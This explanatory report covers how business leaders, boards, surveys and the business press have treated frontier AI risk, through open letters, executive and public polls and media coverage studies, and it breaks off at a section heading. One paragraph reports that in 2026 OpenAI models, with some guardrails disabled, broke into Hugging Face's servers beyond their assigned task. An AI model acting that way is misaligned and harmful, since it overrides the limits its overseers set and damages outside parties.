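# How business leaders, boards and the business press have engaged with the risks of frontier AI

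## Frontier AI, its risks and the business people who debate them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models write, program, analyse documents and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A handful of companies build them. Since 2023 many executives, including the heads of some of those companies, have said publicly that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Yet most of what companies have done about AI risk concerns narrower dangers, such as lawsuits, data leaks and damage to reputation. The question of whether companies' actions match their executives' statements comes up in every form of business engagement with AI, from annual reports to shareholder votes.

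Which AI models count as "frontier" changes over time. GPT-4 did in March 2023 but has long since been surpassed. Lawmakers who wanted rules for frontier models alone therefore needed a way to identify them, and for a time they settled on the amount of computing power used in training. The reasoning, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* put it in 2024, was that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most computing power behind them, so unseen abilities, such as real help with building a biological weapon, would probably appear in those models first. The White House used such a threshold in its 2023 executive order on AI, and the European Union followed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned the approach and asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks instead. Either way, such rules apply to very few firms, because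 nearly every company in the world uses AI that somebody else trained.

### Who the business actors are

Developers are companies that train frontier models, and deployers are companies that use models built by others in their own business, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a law firm that drafts contracts with Claude. Deployers far outnumber developers, and the two groups' interests differ enough that claims about what "business" thinks of AI risk are usually about one group or the other.

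Developers have the most to gain. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). When the company listed its shares that November, investors valued it at about $2 trillion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic has also made nearly $900 billion of computing commitments to partners that include Amazon and Google, about 27 times its revenue for those nine months. A developer in this position needs to keep growing to pay its bills, whatever its executives believe about the dangers. Lawsuits, regulation or a faster rival can also hurt it.

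Chip and cloud suppliers earn money whichever developer wins. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in its latest quarter, or 93%, according to CBS News' *Nvidia records strong growth in first earnings report without Jensen Huang*. A general slowdown in AI would hurt such a company more than the failure of any single customer. Suppliers are often investors too. The Korea Times reported that Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Microsoft and Google bought into a $26 billion private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing. Google competes with Anthropic, sells it computing power and owns part of it. Critics call arrangements like these circular financing, because some of the money suppliers invest in a developer comes back to them as orders.

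Deployers hope AI will make work cheaper and faster. They risk errors, leaks of confidential data and dependence on a supplier whose product they cannot inspect. Progress at the frontier matters much less to them than to developers, since most deployers could do well for years with the models they already have.

Some investors chose to back a particular AI developer, but many others will own shares in one through index funds without choosing to. Intropic, a research firm, expects these funds to buy up to 30% of Anthropic's offered shares by the end of 2026. The banks that sold those shares split a $550 million fee, which they keep whatever happens to the price. Insurers collect premiums for taking on other companies' AI losses, and they most fear a single fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once. Trade associations lobby for their members and depend on their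 dues, which is awkward when the developers and deployers among them want opposite rules on who pays for harm. The business press sells subscriptions, advertising and conference tickets. It needs access to the executives it covers while keeping readers' trust that this access has not softened its coverage.

### Catastrophic risk, enterprise risk and jobs

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes very large harm to society, up to human extinction, through misuse or loss of human control. In one example of misuse, a criminal uses a model to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population (Associated Press, published by ABC7 as *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

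Enterprise risk is the chance that AI harms one company's revenue, reputation, security or legal position. For example, an airline's chatbot might promise a refund that the airline's rules forbid, and a court might make the airline pay. The airline would lose some money and some of its reputation, but the harm would be limited to the airline.

Enterprise risk and catastrophic risk differ in size and, just as importantly, in who bears the loss. Shareholders can lose only what they put into a company, so any harm beyond that falls on strangers. A board that counts only the company's own losses would assign the same figure to a bankruptcy and a pandemic, since both take the share price to zero. Even very good management of enterprise risk therefore does not automatically take care of catastrophic risk.

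Some events belong under both headings. The clearest example is a cyberattack carried out by an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its models, one of them still in internal testing, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a start-up. For Hugging Face this was a familiar enterprise risk, a breach to investigate and repair. It was also a small example of the loss of control that some people worry about, because the models went beyond the task people had given them. Observers cited by ABC7 cautioned that staff had switched off some of the guardrails, so the episode is weaker evidence about models in ordinary use than about what they can do. A similar attack in 2025 was misuse, because people intended the break-ins. Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had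 used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies.

Job loss is a third subject, and executives often mean it when they say "AI risk". They often raise all three subjects together. After Anthropic's listing, Amodei named misuse, economic disruption and loss of control, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has recently warned of threats to jobs, of attacks and of addiction to AI companions, according to the Reuters round-up in TimesLIVE. Mass unemployment could do great harm to a society, but it works differently from the other two subjects because an employer that replaces staff with software does so deliberately, usually expecting to save money. A chief executive who predicts that AI will eliminate half of some category of jobs has not addressed whether anyone can keep the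 technology under control, yet a headline that reads "CEO warns of AI danger" may refer to either concern.

### Attention, concern and engagement

Attention means noticing a subject, as when a director reads an article about AI agents or an analyst asks about them on an earnings call. Concern means saying that the subject worries you. Engagement means giving something up, such as time or money, to address it. People easily confuse the three, and may later cite a survey in which executives report worry as proof that companies are acting.

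Two questions help to keep them apart. What did the act cost? And which risk was it about?

The question about cost draws on the study of diplomacy, where governments have to judge whether a rival means what it says. In October 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied that work to AI. It defined costly signals as statements or actions that will make the sender lose political standing, reputation or money if it backs down. The idea is that an observer learns little from a promise that anyone could make and then drop without consequence. CSET distinguished four kinds of cost. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that others can hold against it. It sinks costs when it spends money up front, for example on facilities for testing models. It takes on instalment costs when it agrees to future checks, such as continuing verification of its systems.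 It takes on reducible costs when it spends money it may earn back, for example on research into interpretable models.

Public statements can have consequences for the companies that make them, though often they don't. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and release of its systems for as long as safety required, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Making this promise required almost no sacrifice. Breaking it might do considerable damage to the company's standing with shareholders, staff and customers who remember it, but only if outsiders can tell that it has been broken, and "as long as is necessary" is hard to check from outside. A promise with a date or a measurable limit would constrain the company more.

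Asking which risk a company has acted on also helps avoid mistaking engagement with enterprise risk for engagement with catastrophic risk. A bank that forbids its staff to paste client records into a chatbot gives up some convenience and probably some productivity, so it is engaging, but only with enterprise risk. A chief executive who signs a sentence about human extinction has addressed catastrophic risk but given up almost nothing, so the signature shows concern rather than engagement. Spending on stronger cybersecurity is more difficult to classify, because it protects a developer's trade secrets and also makes it harder for a hostile government to steal a dangerous model. An outsider can seldom tell which of the two risks persuaded the board.

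### What business leaders wrote and signed, 2015 to 2025

Business figures were voicing concern about AI before today's developers had products to sell. In 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He thought an evil machine was less likely to wipe people out than an indifferent one pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that humans are using.

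In the second part of the essay, Altman asked governments to regulate AI. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and submit parts of their code to outside review. He wanted a new agency to run this and generous funding for groups that complied. He doubted that any of these safeguards would prevent more than accidents. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

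OpenAI did not yet exist, so Altman had no AI product to promote, which is a reason to take the essay as his honest opinion. But the essay is poor evidence of how he would act once he had an AI company to restrain.

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and binding on every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. Developers were to use the time to work on shared safety protocols under independent audit. The letter's concerns included propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control of civilisation.

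The business people who signed were mostly founders and chief executives from outside the leading developers: Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, co-founders of Skype, Pinterest and Ripple, and the head of Getty Images. Another signatory, Emad Mostaque, ran the AI developer Stability AI. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but no executive of OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* states that the pause concerned only the largest developers' frontier training runs, so most signatories were asking other people to stop. Musk, however, announced his own AI developer, xAI, that July.

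The pause letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, by the Future of Life Institute's count. The institute admitted that pranksters had added false names in the first days, and it then tightened its checks on the names at the top of the list (Future of Life Institute, 2023). No developer paused, and six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

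The leading developers' chief executives did sign the next statement, *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Mostaque, Gates, Microsoft's chief technology officer, a senior vice-president of Google and two co-founders of xAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted the same day that Meta's leaders had not signed. The prominent signatories included almost no deployers; there was a president of HTC's China business, but no head of a bank, a retailer or a carmaker.

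The sentence is very clear about which risk it means, and it doesn't mention jobs, bias or lawsuits. It also commits nobody to anything, as the organisers intended. They wanted people to be able to say publicly that they took the worst risks seriously, and to know that others did too. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), defends the sentence on those grounds. He thinks the pause letter did harm by comparison, because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who raised the subject.

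On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, with a request somewhere between the two. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably. Nobody would have had to stop work on existing products. But Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were all pursuing superintelligence at the time, so the prohibition would have affected their main business plans.

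Their chief executives were not among the signatories that the organisers announced. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Wozniak, Richard Branson of Virgin and Andre Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche, as business leaders, and Mostaque among AI executives. The only people it mentions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are researchers. Musk, who had signed the March 2023 letter, was also missing from the list a day after the launch, according to the blog Mr Branding (2025).

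The absent executives may still have cared, since people who worry a great deal about AI can think a particular proposal is a bad one. Mowshowitz himself refused to sign the pause letter. The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the 2025 statement, arguing that no one could enforce such a prohibition without a global body of alarming power, and that a rule of "not until proven safe" might block the research that would establish safety. Tegmark replied that campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, describes the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

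Still, the record up to the end of 2025 is fairly lopsided. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement, which asked nothing of their companies, but they are not among the prominent signatories of either statement that asked for some AI development to stop. The record covers only four statements, however, and Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown on their own terms in September 2026.

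## What executives and the public say they fear

Surveys include executives who disagree with the open letters or would never sign a public statement. Many of them run companies that deploy AI, and few such companies are represented among the signatories. Answering a survey doesn't commit an executive to anything, so the results measure concern rather than engagement. They also depend heavily on the question, and a headline about "worried CEOs" could refer to any of several. Pollsters have asked executives whether AI could destroy humanity, whether it threatens their industry, whether it will eliminate jobs and how much companies should spend on making it safe.

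### The Yale poll of June 2023

In June 2023, two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management polled 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, at an event he had convened. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that 34% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years and 8% said it could do so within five. The remaining 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

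Adding the first two groups gives the 42% that made the news. If the 119 had been a random sample of chief executives, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 119), or about plus or minus 9 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly have been between 33% and 51%.

But the executives were not a random sample, and the formula accounts only for random sampling error. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* describes an online gathering of more than 250 leaders from business, media, government, academia and entertainment, held to honour the film director and discuss AI. The organisers chose whom to invite, the guests chose whether to attend, and the executives among them chose whether to answer. Any of these choices could have biased the result. Suppose that only 20% of all chief executives thought AI might destroy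 humanity, but that they were three times as likely as the others to attend and answer. The poll would then count 60 worried executives for every 80 unworried ones, or 43%. If worried executives had instead been less likely to take part, the poll would have understated their share. Polling a bigger audience of the same kind would reduce the 9-point margin of error but not this bias.

The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. An executive who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and one who puts it at one in two could both agree that AI has the "potential" to destroy humanity. The published answers include no obvious option for someone who expects the danger in 2050. Accounts of the survey also attribute different attitudes to the executives. In Taylor's account, they say AI could destroy humanity, in Chief Executive's they expect that it might, and in Fortune's headline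 they fear it.

Few of these executives had turned against AI. About 87% rejected the idea that its opportunity was overstated, according to Chief Executive. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% thought both that AI could destroy humanity and that its promise was not exaggerated. Walmart's Doug McMillon told the gathering that his company often felt limited only by its imagination. The poll is good evidence that many prominent executives in mid-2023 would say, when asked, that AI could destroy humanity. It doesn't show what share of all executives would have agreed, and it is now more than three years old.

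### Just Capital's quarterly surveys

Just Capital, an American non-profit that polls the public about how companies should behave, has run a more regular series since autumn 2025. It puts similar questions to investors, US adults and "corporate leaders". The last group consists of senior executives and some board members, who in the first three waves came from organisations with at least 500 employees. Just Capital has named the later waves after the season of publication, which can mislead. Executives in the "fall 2026" wave answered in July, before Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown that September.

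| Wave | When people answered | Investors | Corporate leaders | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | September to November 2025 | 98 | 111 | 2,052 |
| Spring 2026 | January 2026 | 100 | 103 | 1,000 |
| Summer 2026 | April 2026 | 102 | 105 | 1,000 |
| Fall 2026 | July 2026 | 128 | 104 | 1,000 |

Just Capital asks respondents to rate their concern about several AI issues from 1 to 10, and counts those who choose one of the top three scores as highly concerned. In the first wave, 46% of corporate leaders were highly concerned about safety and security, and 26% about the United States falling behind other countries. Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) reports more concern about safety among investors, at 62%, and the public, at 53%. By January 2026, 52% of leaders were highly concerned about safety, slightly more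 than among investors or the public, and 32% were highly concerned about competitiveness. According to Just Capital's *Americans’ Views on Business 2026* (2026), all three groups were still more concerned about safety than competitiveness in July.

That finding is useful because "we must not lose to China" is a common argument against slowing down. But Just Capital defines safety and security very broadly, as preventing accidents, misuse or other harmful consequences of AI systems, which covers both a leaked customer database and an engineered pandemic. When respondents in the first wave ranked five specific safety risks, 65% of corporate leaders put disinformation first or second, and 49% put malicious use there. Only 21% of corporate leaders and 12% of investors ranked loss of control that high. Executives who say they worry about AI safety seem to be thinking mostly about what people will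 do with AI.

In January loss of control fell further in the ranking. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) suggests that respondents may have become more realistic about near-term risks. The drop may also reflect a change in the survey, because Just Capital had lengthened the list from five risks to seven, adding items such as inaccurate outputs and data breaches. If everyone names two risks, that change lowers the average share choosing each risk from 40% to 29%. One of the new items, "erosion of human oversight", must also have attracted some people who would otherwise have chosen loss of control. By April loss of control had risen again, though it still ranked low.

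Other changes between waves need the same caution. The 98 investors in the first wave had all registered for one Robin Hood Foundation conference, and only 56 were institutional investors. A research firm, NewtonX, recruited the investors for later waves. The public sample changed too, because in January and April 2026 Just Capital left out adults who neither used AI nor had any interest in it. The share of investors highly concerned about safety went from 62% to 50% and back to 62%. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) links the return to 62% to events such as Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model, which the company considered too dangerous to release. But with about 100 investors in each wave, two random samples could differ by 12 points even if opinion had not changed. The rise in investors' concern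 about social stability over the same months, from 38% to 55%, is harder to attribute to chance.

### What the 5% for safety means

Just Capital also asked what share of a company's AI investment should go to safety. The first report presents the result as a gap between expectations and plans, with investors and the public expecting companies to spend more than 5% while corporate leaders "say they plan to allocate between 1 and 5%".

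The chart in the same report covers all three groups but describes the figure differently, as the percentage that companies *should* spend. In the summer 2026 report, which is clearer, 59% of the public and 56% of investors said companies should spend more than 5%, while 54% of corporate leaders said that up to 5% was appropriate. So the gap is between opinions about how much companies should spend. None of the first three reports gives a figure for what any company does spend. Outsiders would struggle to find one, since Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that nearly half of the 1,002 large companies checked in August 2026 disclosed nothing on any of nine AI topics.

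Even as a difference of opinion, the gap is hard to measure because Just Capital reports the answers in three bands: nothing, up to 5% and more than 5%. An executive who favours 5% and a voter who favours 6% fall in different bands although they nearly agree, while voters who favour 6% and 40% fall in the same one. The bands also make it hard to tell whose views are changing. The share of leaders content with up to 5% fell from 66% in January to 54% in April, but the samples are so small that this may not reflect a real change of opinion.

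The percentage also depends on its base, which excludes infrastructure in the later reports. A retailer that spends $20 million a year on AI, not counting infrastructure, would reach the 5% line by spending $1 million on safety. One executive Just Capital interviewed, the head of technology at a medical device maker, said business leaders were increasingly willing to pay for safety because they were asking where the company's design documents go and how to secure them. Securing documents is a sensible use of money, but it addresses enterprise risk. Deployers may well mean little else by "AI safety", so even a company that spent 10% might do nothing about catastrophic risk.

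### AI as the top risk to an industry

AI topped the list of industry risks in a February 2026 survey of chief executives of large American companies. The Conference Board, a business membership organisation and think tank, runs the survey every quarter with The Business Council, an association of chief executives. Of the 142 who answered, 60% named AI or new technology as a top risk to their industry, up from 53% the quarter before, according to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026). It was the first time AI had led the list since the survey added it as an option in 2024. In The Conference Board's *US CEO Confidence*, Roger Ferguson of The Business Council describes AI as "just edging out" geopolitical risks.

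Sonnenfeld's Yale survey asked about the risk to humanity, while The Conference Board asked about the risk to the respondent's industry, so the two figures, 42% and 60%, don't show that executives have grown more afraid. Axios attributed The Conference Board's result to the stock market, where a viral report or a stray announcement about AI could lower an established company's share price, and where Microsoft had lost 15% since the start of the year. A software executive who expects AI to make the company's main product worthless would name AI as the top risk to the industry, but could still have told Yale that AI will never destroy humanity.

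People who think AI may escape human control have a reason to want slower progress, while those who fear that a competitor will use AI better have a reason to buy more of it quickly. The rest of the February survey fits the fear of competitors much better. The Conference Board's confidence index rose 11 points to 59 (above 50 means more optimism than pessimism), and 35% of chief executives expected to raise their capital spending, up from 22%.

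Larger international surveys found similar concerns. In a Conference Board survey of 771 chief executives worldwide in late 2025, 30% picked AI as a social or technological trend likely to hurt their business in 2026, more than picked any other. The Conference Board's *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026* attributes this to uneven returns, missing skills, changing regulation and weak governance. In a 2026 study of 843 chief executives by the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, 48% called the adoption and impact of AI an extremely critical challenge, up from 37% a year earlier. "Adoption" here includes the worry of getting too little out of AI, and half of the respondents listed AI investment among the three most important changes they were making. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 1,400 chief executives for its 2026 outlook. They cited ethics, including privacy, bias, accountability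 and transparency, more often than any other obstacle to introducing AI, at 57%, according to People Matters' *31% flag cyber risks, 28% cite economic uncertainty*. Yet 79% called AI a top investment priority.

The Conference Board's survey for the fourth quarter of 2026, which 131 chief executives answered between 21 September and 5 October, is the best available evidence on whether that September's public argument changed executives' minds. *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (Peck, 2026) reported that concern about cybersecurity, AI and geopolitics had risen significantly in three months, and that 94% of the executives counted cybersecurity threats among their top AI-related concerns. The confidence index fell from 52 to 46. The warnings about AI may not explain the decline, because energy prices had jumped at the same time and The Conference Board's chief economist blamed inflation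 and international tension for the executives' pessimism. Despite that pessimism, 53% planned to keep their capital investment plans and 36% expected to increase them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CEO Confidence Index Falls to 46 as Economic Outlook Weakens* (2026).

Cybersecurity can be an enterprise risk or a catastrophic one, and the published results do not show how many of the executives were thinking beyond their own company. The results also contain nothing comparable to Yale's question about humanity.

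### Jamie Dimon, alarmed and calm about jobs

Executives talk about job losses more concretely than about extinction, and their predictions again vary with the question. In Just Capital's April 2026 survey, 52% of corporate leaders thought the most likely effect of AI over the next two to three years would be fewer entry-level positions. Another 22% expected large-scale job losses, up from 13% in January. Just Capital calls that a 70% jump, which amounts to about ten more people (13 of 103 in January and 23 of 105 in April). In the Conference Board's autumn survey, 33% of executives planned to expand their workforce and 31% planned to reduce it. According to Peck, KPMG reported on the same day that 89% of American chief executives expected to employ more people within three years.

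Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank and a heavy user of AI, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026 that AI "may go too fast for society", as Observer reported. He predicted civil unrest if two million truck drivers went all at once from earning $150,000 a year to jobs that might pay $25,000. He wanted governments to retrain and relocate people and to support their incomes. He expected JPMorgan to have fewer employees in five years, but said the bank would accept a slower rollout of AI if necessary "to save society".

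By July, Dimon was telling people to stop being "breathless" about AI and jobs. He argued that technology has historically created new work, and that JPMorgan retrains and redeploys people rather than cutting headcount (Revell, 2026, *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs*).

Dimon may have changed his mind between January and July, but the two sets of remarks are compatible. In January he warned of unrest if millions of people lost their jobs at once and nobody helped them. In July he based his reassurance on what technology has done to employment over the long run. An economy can create plenty of jobs over thirty years and still leave a fifty-year-old truck driver much worse off in the first three. Even his statements about JPMorgan can both be true, since a bank that moves people into new posts and doesn't replace those who retire will shrink without large layoffs. His emphasis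 clearly changed, though, and a journalist could have used accurate quotes to present him as either alarmed or calm.

Neither set of remarks was about catastrophic risk. The closest Dimon came to engaging with it was his offer to go slower, but that depended on governments first giving companies incentives to slow down, so it required nothing of JPMorgan when he made it.

### What the public says

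Pollsters have asked the American public much blunter questions than they usually put to executives. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 73% said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. While 30% wanted work on powerful AI to pause until its safety could be assessed, 47% wanted it to slow down for the same purpose, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted a faster one. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the source of these figures, also reports that 81% put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate and that 74% had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Still, 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly summarises its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development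 but not stop it.

The difference between Yale's 42% and Quinnipiac's 73% does not measure a gap between executives and the public. The polls were taken more than three years apart, and concern about a possible threat at some unstated time is weaker than the belief that AI could destroy humanity within ten years.

Public caution about AI extends to the people who use it most. In Just Capital's poll of 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026, 72% of all respondents and 78% of daily AI users supported pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Less frequent users were more likely to be unsure, but no more likely to oppose a pause (Just Capital, 2026). Daily users were also more likely to think that stronger competition from Chinese models would be a major problem during a pause (46%, against 33% of all adults). As among executives, the word "safety" covered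 several worries. When Just Capital asked supporters of a pause which concern they most wanted addressed, 21% named data privacy and security, 20% named AI safety, loss of control or AI causing harm, and 23% named nothing in particular. "Pausing or slowing" is also a broad phrase, and the Quinnipiac results suggest that most of its supporters want the milder option.

People can support a slowdown and still have good experiences with AI. Between 30 September and 2 October, after weeks of public argument about the dangers, Just Capital asked another 1,010 adults about their own experience with AI. Their answers were positive on balance, often because AI helped them at work, but they were much less optimistic about where it was heading.

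Executives and the public answer the same questions in Just Capital's quarterly surveys, which makes the surveys better for comparing the two groups directly than any pair of separate polls. In January 2026, 52% of corporate leaders and 47% of the public were highly concerned about AI safety, a difference well within the margin of error. The groups differed more in what they expected from AI overall. In April, 90% of leaders thought AI would be a net positive for society within five years, compared with 70% of the public, and 98% of leaders expected it to benefit their own company.

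Executives were more likely than the public to favour stricter oversight of AI in general, but less supportive of specific policies. In January, 78% of executives said AI should face more oversight than social media has had, compared with 59% of the public. In the first survey, which asked about particular policies, majorities of the public backed government action in every area listed, even if it slowed innovation or raised costs. Executives favoured rules on misinformation, consumer protection and intellectual property, but were less supportive of taxes on AI profits and extended financial support for workers who lose their jobs.

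## How the business press covers AI risk

Most people know executives' views on AI only through what journalists choose to quote. Business newspapers, magazines and trade journals are particularly influential because directors, investors and managers read them for work. One complaint about these outlets is that they neglected AI safety. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes nearly the opposite complaint about the media in general, that they flooded readers with doomsday scenarios after ChatGPT appeared. Both complaints are about the amount of coverage, so counting articles could in principle test them.

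### Volume, prominence, frame and sourcing

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. A total like that means little without a comparison, and researchers choose different ones. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) explain in *Disappointment or hype?* that sociologists who study expectations about technology look for a rise over earlier years, while communication researchers care more about a subject's share of all news. If a newspaper went from 5 articles a year on a subject to 50, the sociologists would see a boom, even though the subject could still be a tiny share of the newspaper's coverage.

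Counting articles doesn't measure their prominence, meaning where they appear and how much space they get. Freethink recalls that TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover in June 2023, with the letters A and I highlighted. Many people who never opened the magazine will have seen that cover.

A frame is the angle from which a journalist tells a story. An article about a researcher resigning from an AI company can focus on the danger he describes, his quarrel with his employer, or what investors think, and all three versions can be accurate. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) proposes four categories of frame: conceptualisation, newness, user experience and evaluation. Many studies record only whether an article dwells more on benefits or on drawbacks, which covers only evaluation.

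A Tech Policy Press study of sourcing listed everyone mentioned or quoted in a sample of New York Times articles on AI from early 2024. It also examined how the articles presented people from outside the industry, since readers are unlikely to take a critic seriously if the reporter introduces them as a crank.

A newspaper can do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest. Suppose a financial newspaper mentions human extinction in 200 articles a year, always in a sentence near the end of a report on some developer's valuation that quotes the developer. Its volume of coverage is high, but the coverage has low prominence, frames the subject as a market story and relies on the company as its only source.

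### The Wall Street Journal and two general papers

Vicsek and colleagues offer the most useful comparison of a business newspaper with general ones. They collected all 208 articles mainly about AI that The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post published online between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article by whether benefits or costs dominated. The last column below shows article counts calculated from the published percentages.

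| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs | Number mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% | 27 |
| The New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% | 26 |
| The Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% | 24 |

The Journal wrote so much more about AI than the other two papers that, even at 27%, it published slightly more cost-led articles than either of them, so the percentage alone is weak evidence of neglect. It carried as much criticism of AI as the Post, and about four times as many favourable articles.

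Most of that criticism was not about catastrophic risk. Across the three papers, 53% of articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, while only 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or a technology running out of control. Just a few raised a threat to humanity's existence. A tally of "costs" therefore combines two opposite concerns, that AI is too weak to do its job and that it may become too strong to control. The Journal also ran pieces challenging AI hype, including one headlined "Why artificial intelligence isn't intelligent".

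An article's framing was closely linked to whom it quoted. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly about benefits. Among articles that quoted nobody with such a stake, including those that quoted no one at all, the figure was 12%. Part of this difference probably comes from the choice of subject, because a reporter writing about a product launch will call the company that made the product. When The New York Times quoted only interested parties, 38% of its articles still focused mainly on costs, because its journalists added their own criticism. At the Journal, the figure was 7%. These two percentages rest on small numbers, since only 52 articles in the whole sample relied on interested parties alone.

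All of this predates ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Before then, very few of the Journal's readers had used a chatbot, and its coverage may have changed a good deal since.

### Executives as the usual sources

Companies have supplied much of the news about AI for years. In 2018 researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed eight months of reporting by six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Its *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that 33% of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. These were general outlets, so an industry-led agenda was not unique to the business press.

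Executives still supply much of the press commentary on AI. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles published in the first half of 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. In its chart of the main commentator groups, chief executives account for 30% and other senior executives for 25%, compared with 22% for regulators and 14% for academics. The summary's figure for chief executives, "almost half", doesn't match the chart. The report doesn't separate business outlets from general ones, and its publisher, CARMA, sells media measurement to companies.

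Musk, Altman and Amodei together received 75% of the coverage given to the ten leading individual voices. Readers therefore hear about AI risk largely from the heads of companies that develop AI, and much less from the companies that deploy it. Anthropic had been talking about safety for years before its share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17%. Sanchis attributes the rise to the company's clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls.

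Trade journals, which serve a single industry, appear to cover AI more favourably than general newspapers do. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and coded the tone of each headline and subheading. In trade media, 54% were positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% positive and 34% negative in national news media. Regulation was the main subject of 6% of trade articles and 18% of national ones.

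The study provides good evidence about trade journals but little about the financial press, because it groups Børsen, Denmark's business daily, with the national papers. It also doesn't focus on AI safety. Its sample would include an article on a car dealer's new chatbot but not one on whether Anthropic can control its models, a subject that a trade journal for car dealers has no obvious duty to cover.

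### How much coverage concerns catastrophe

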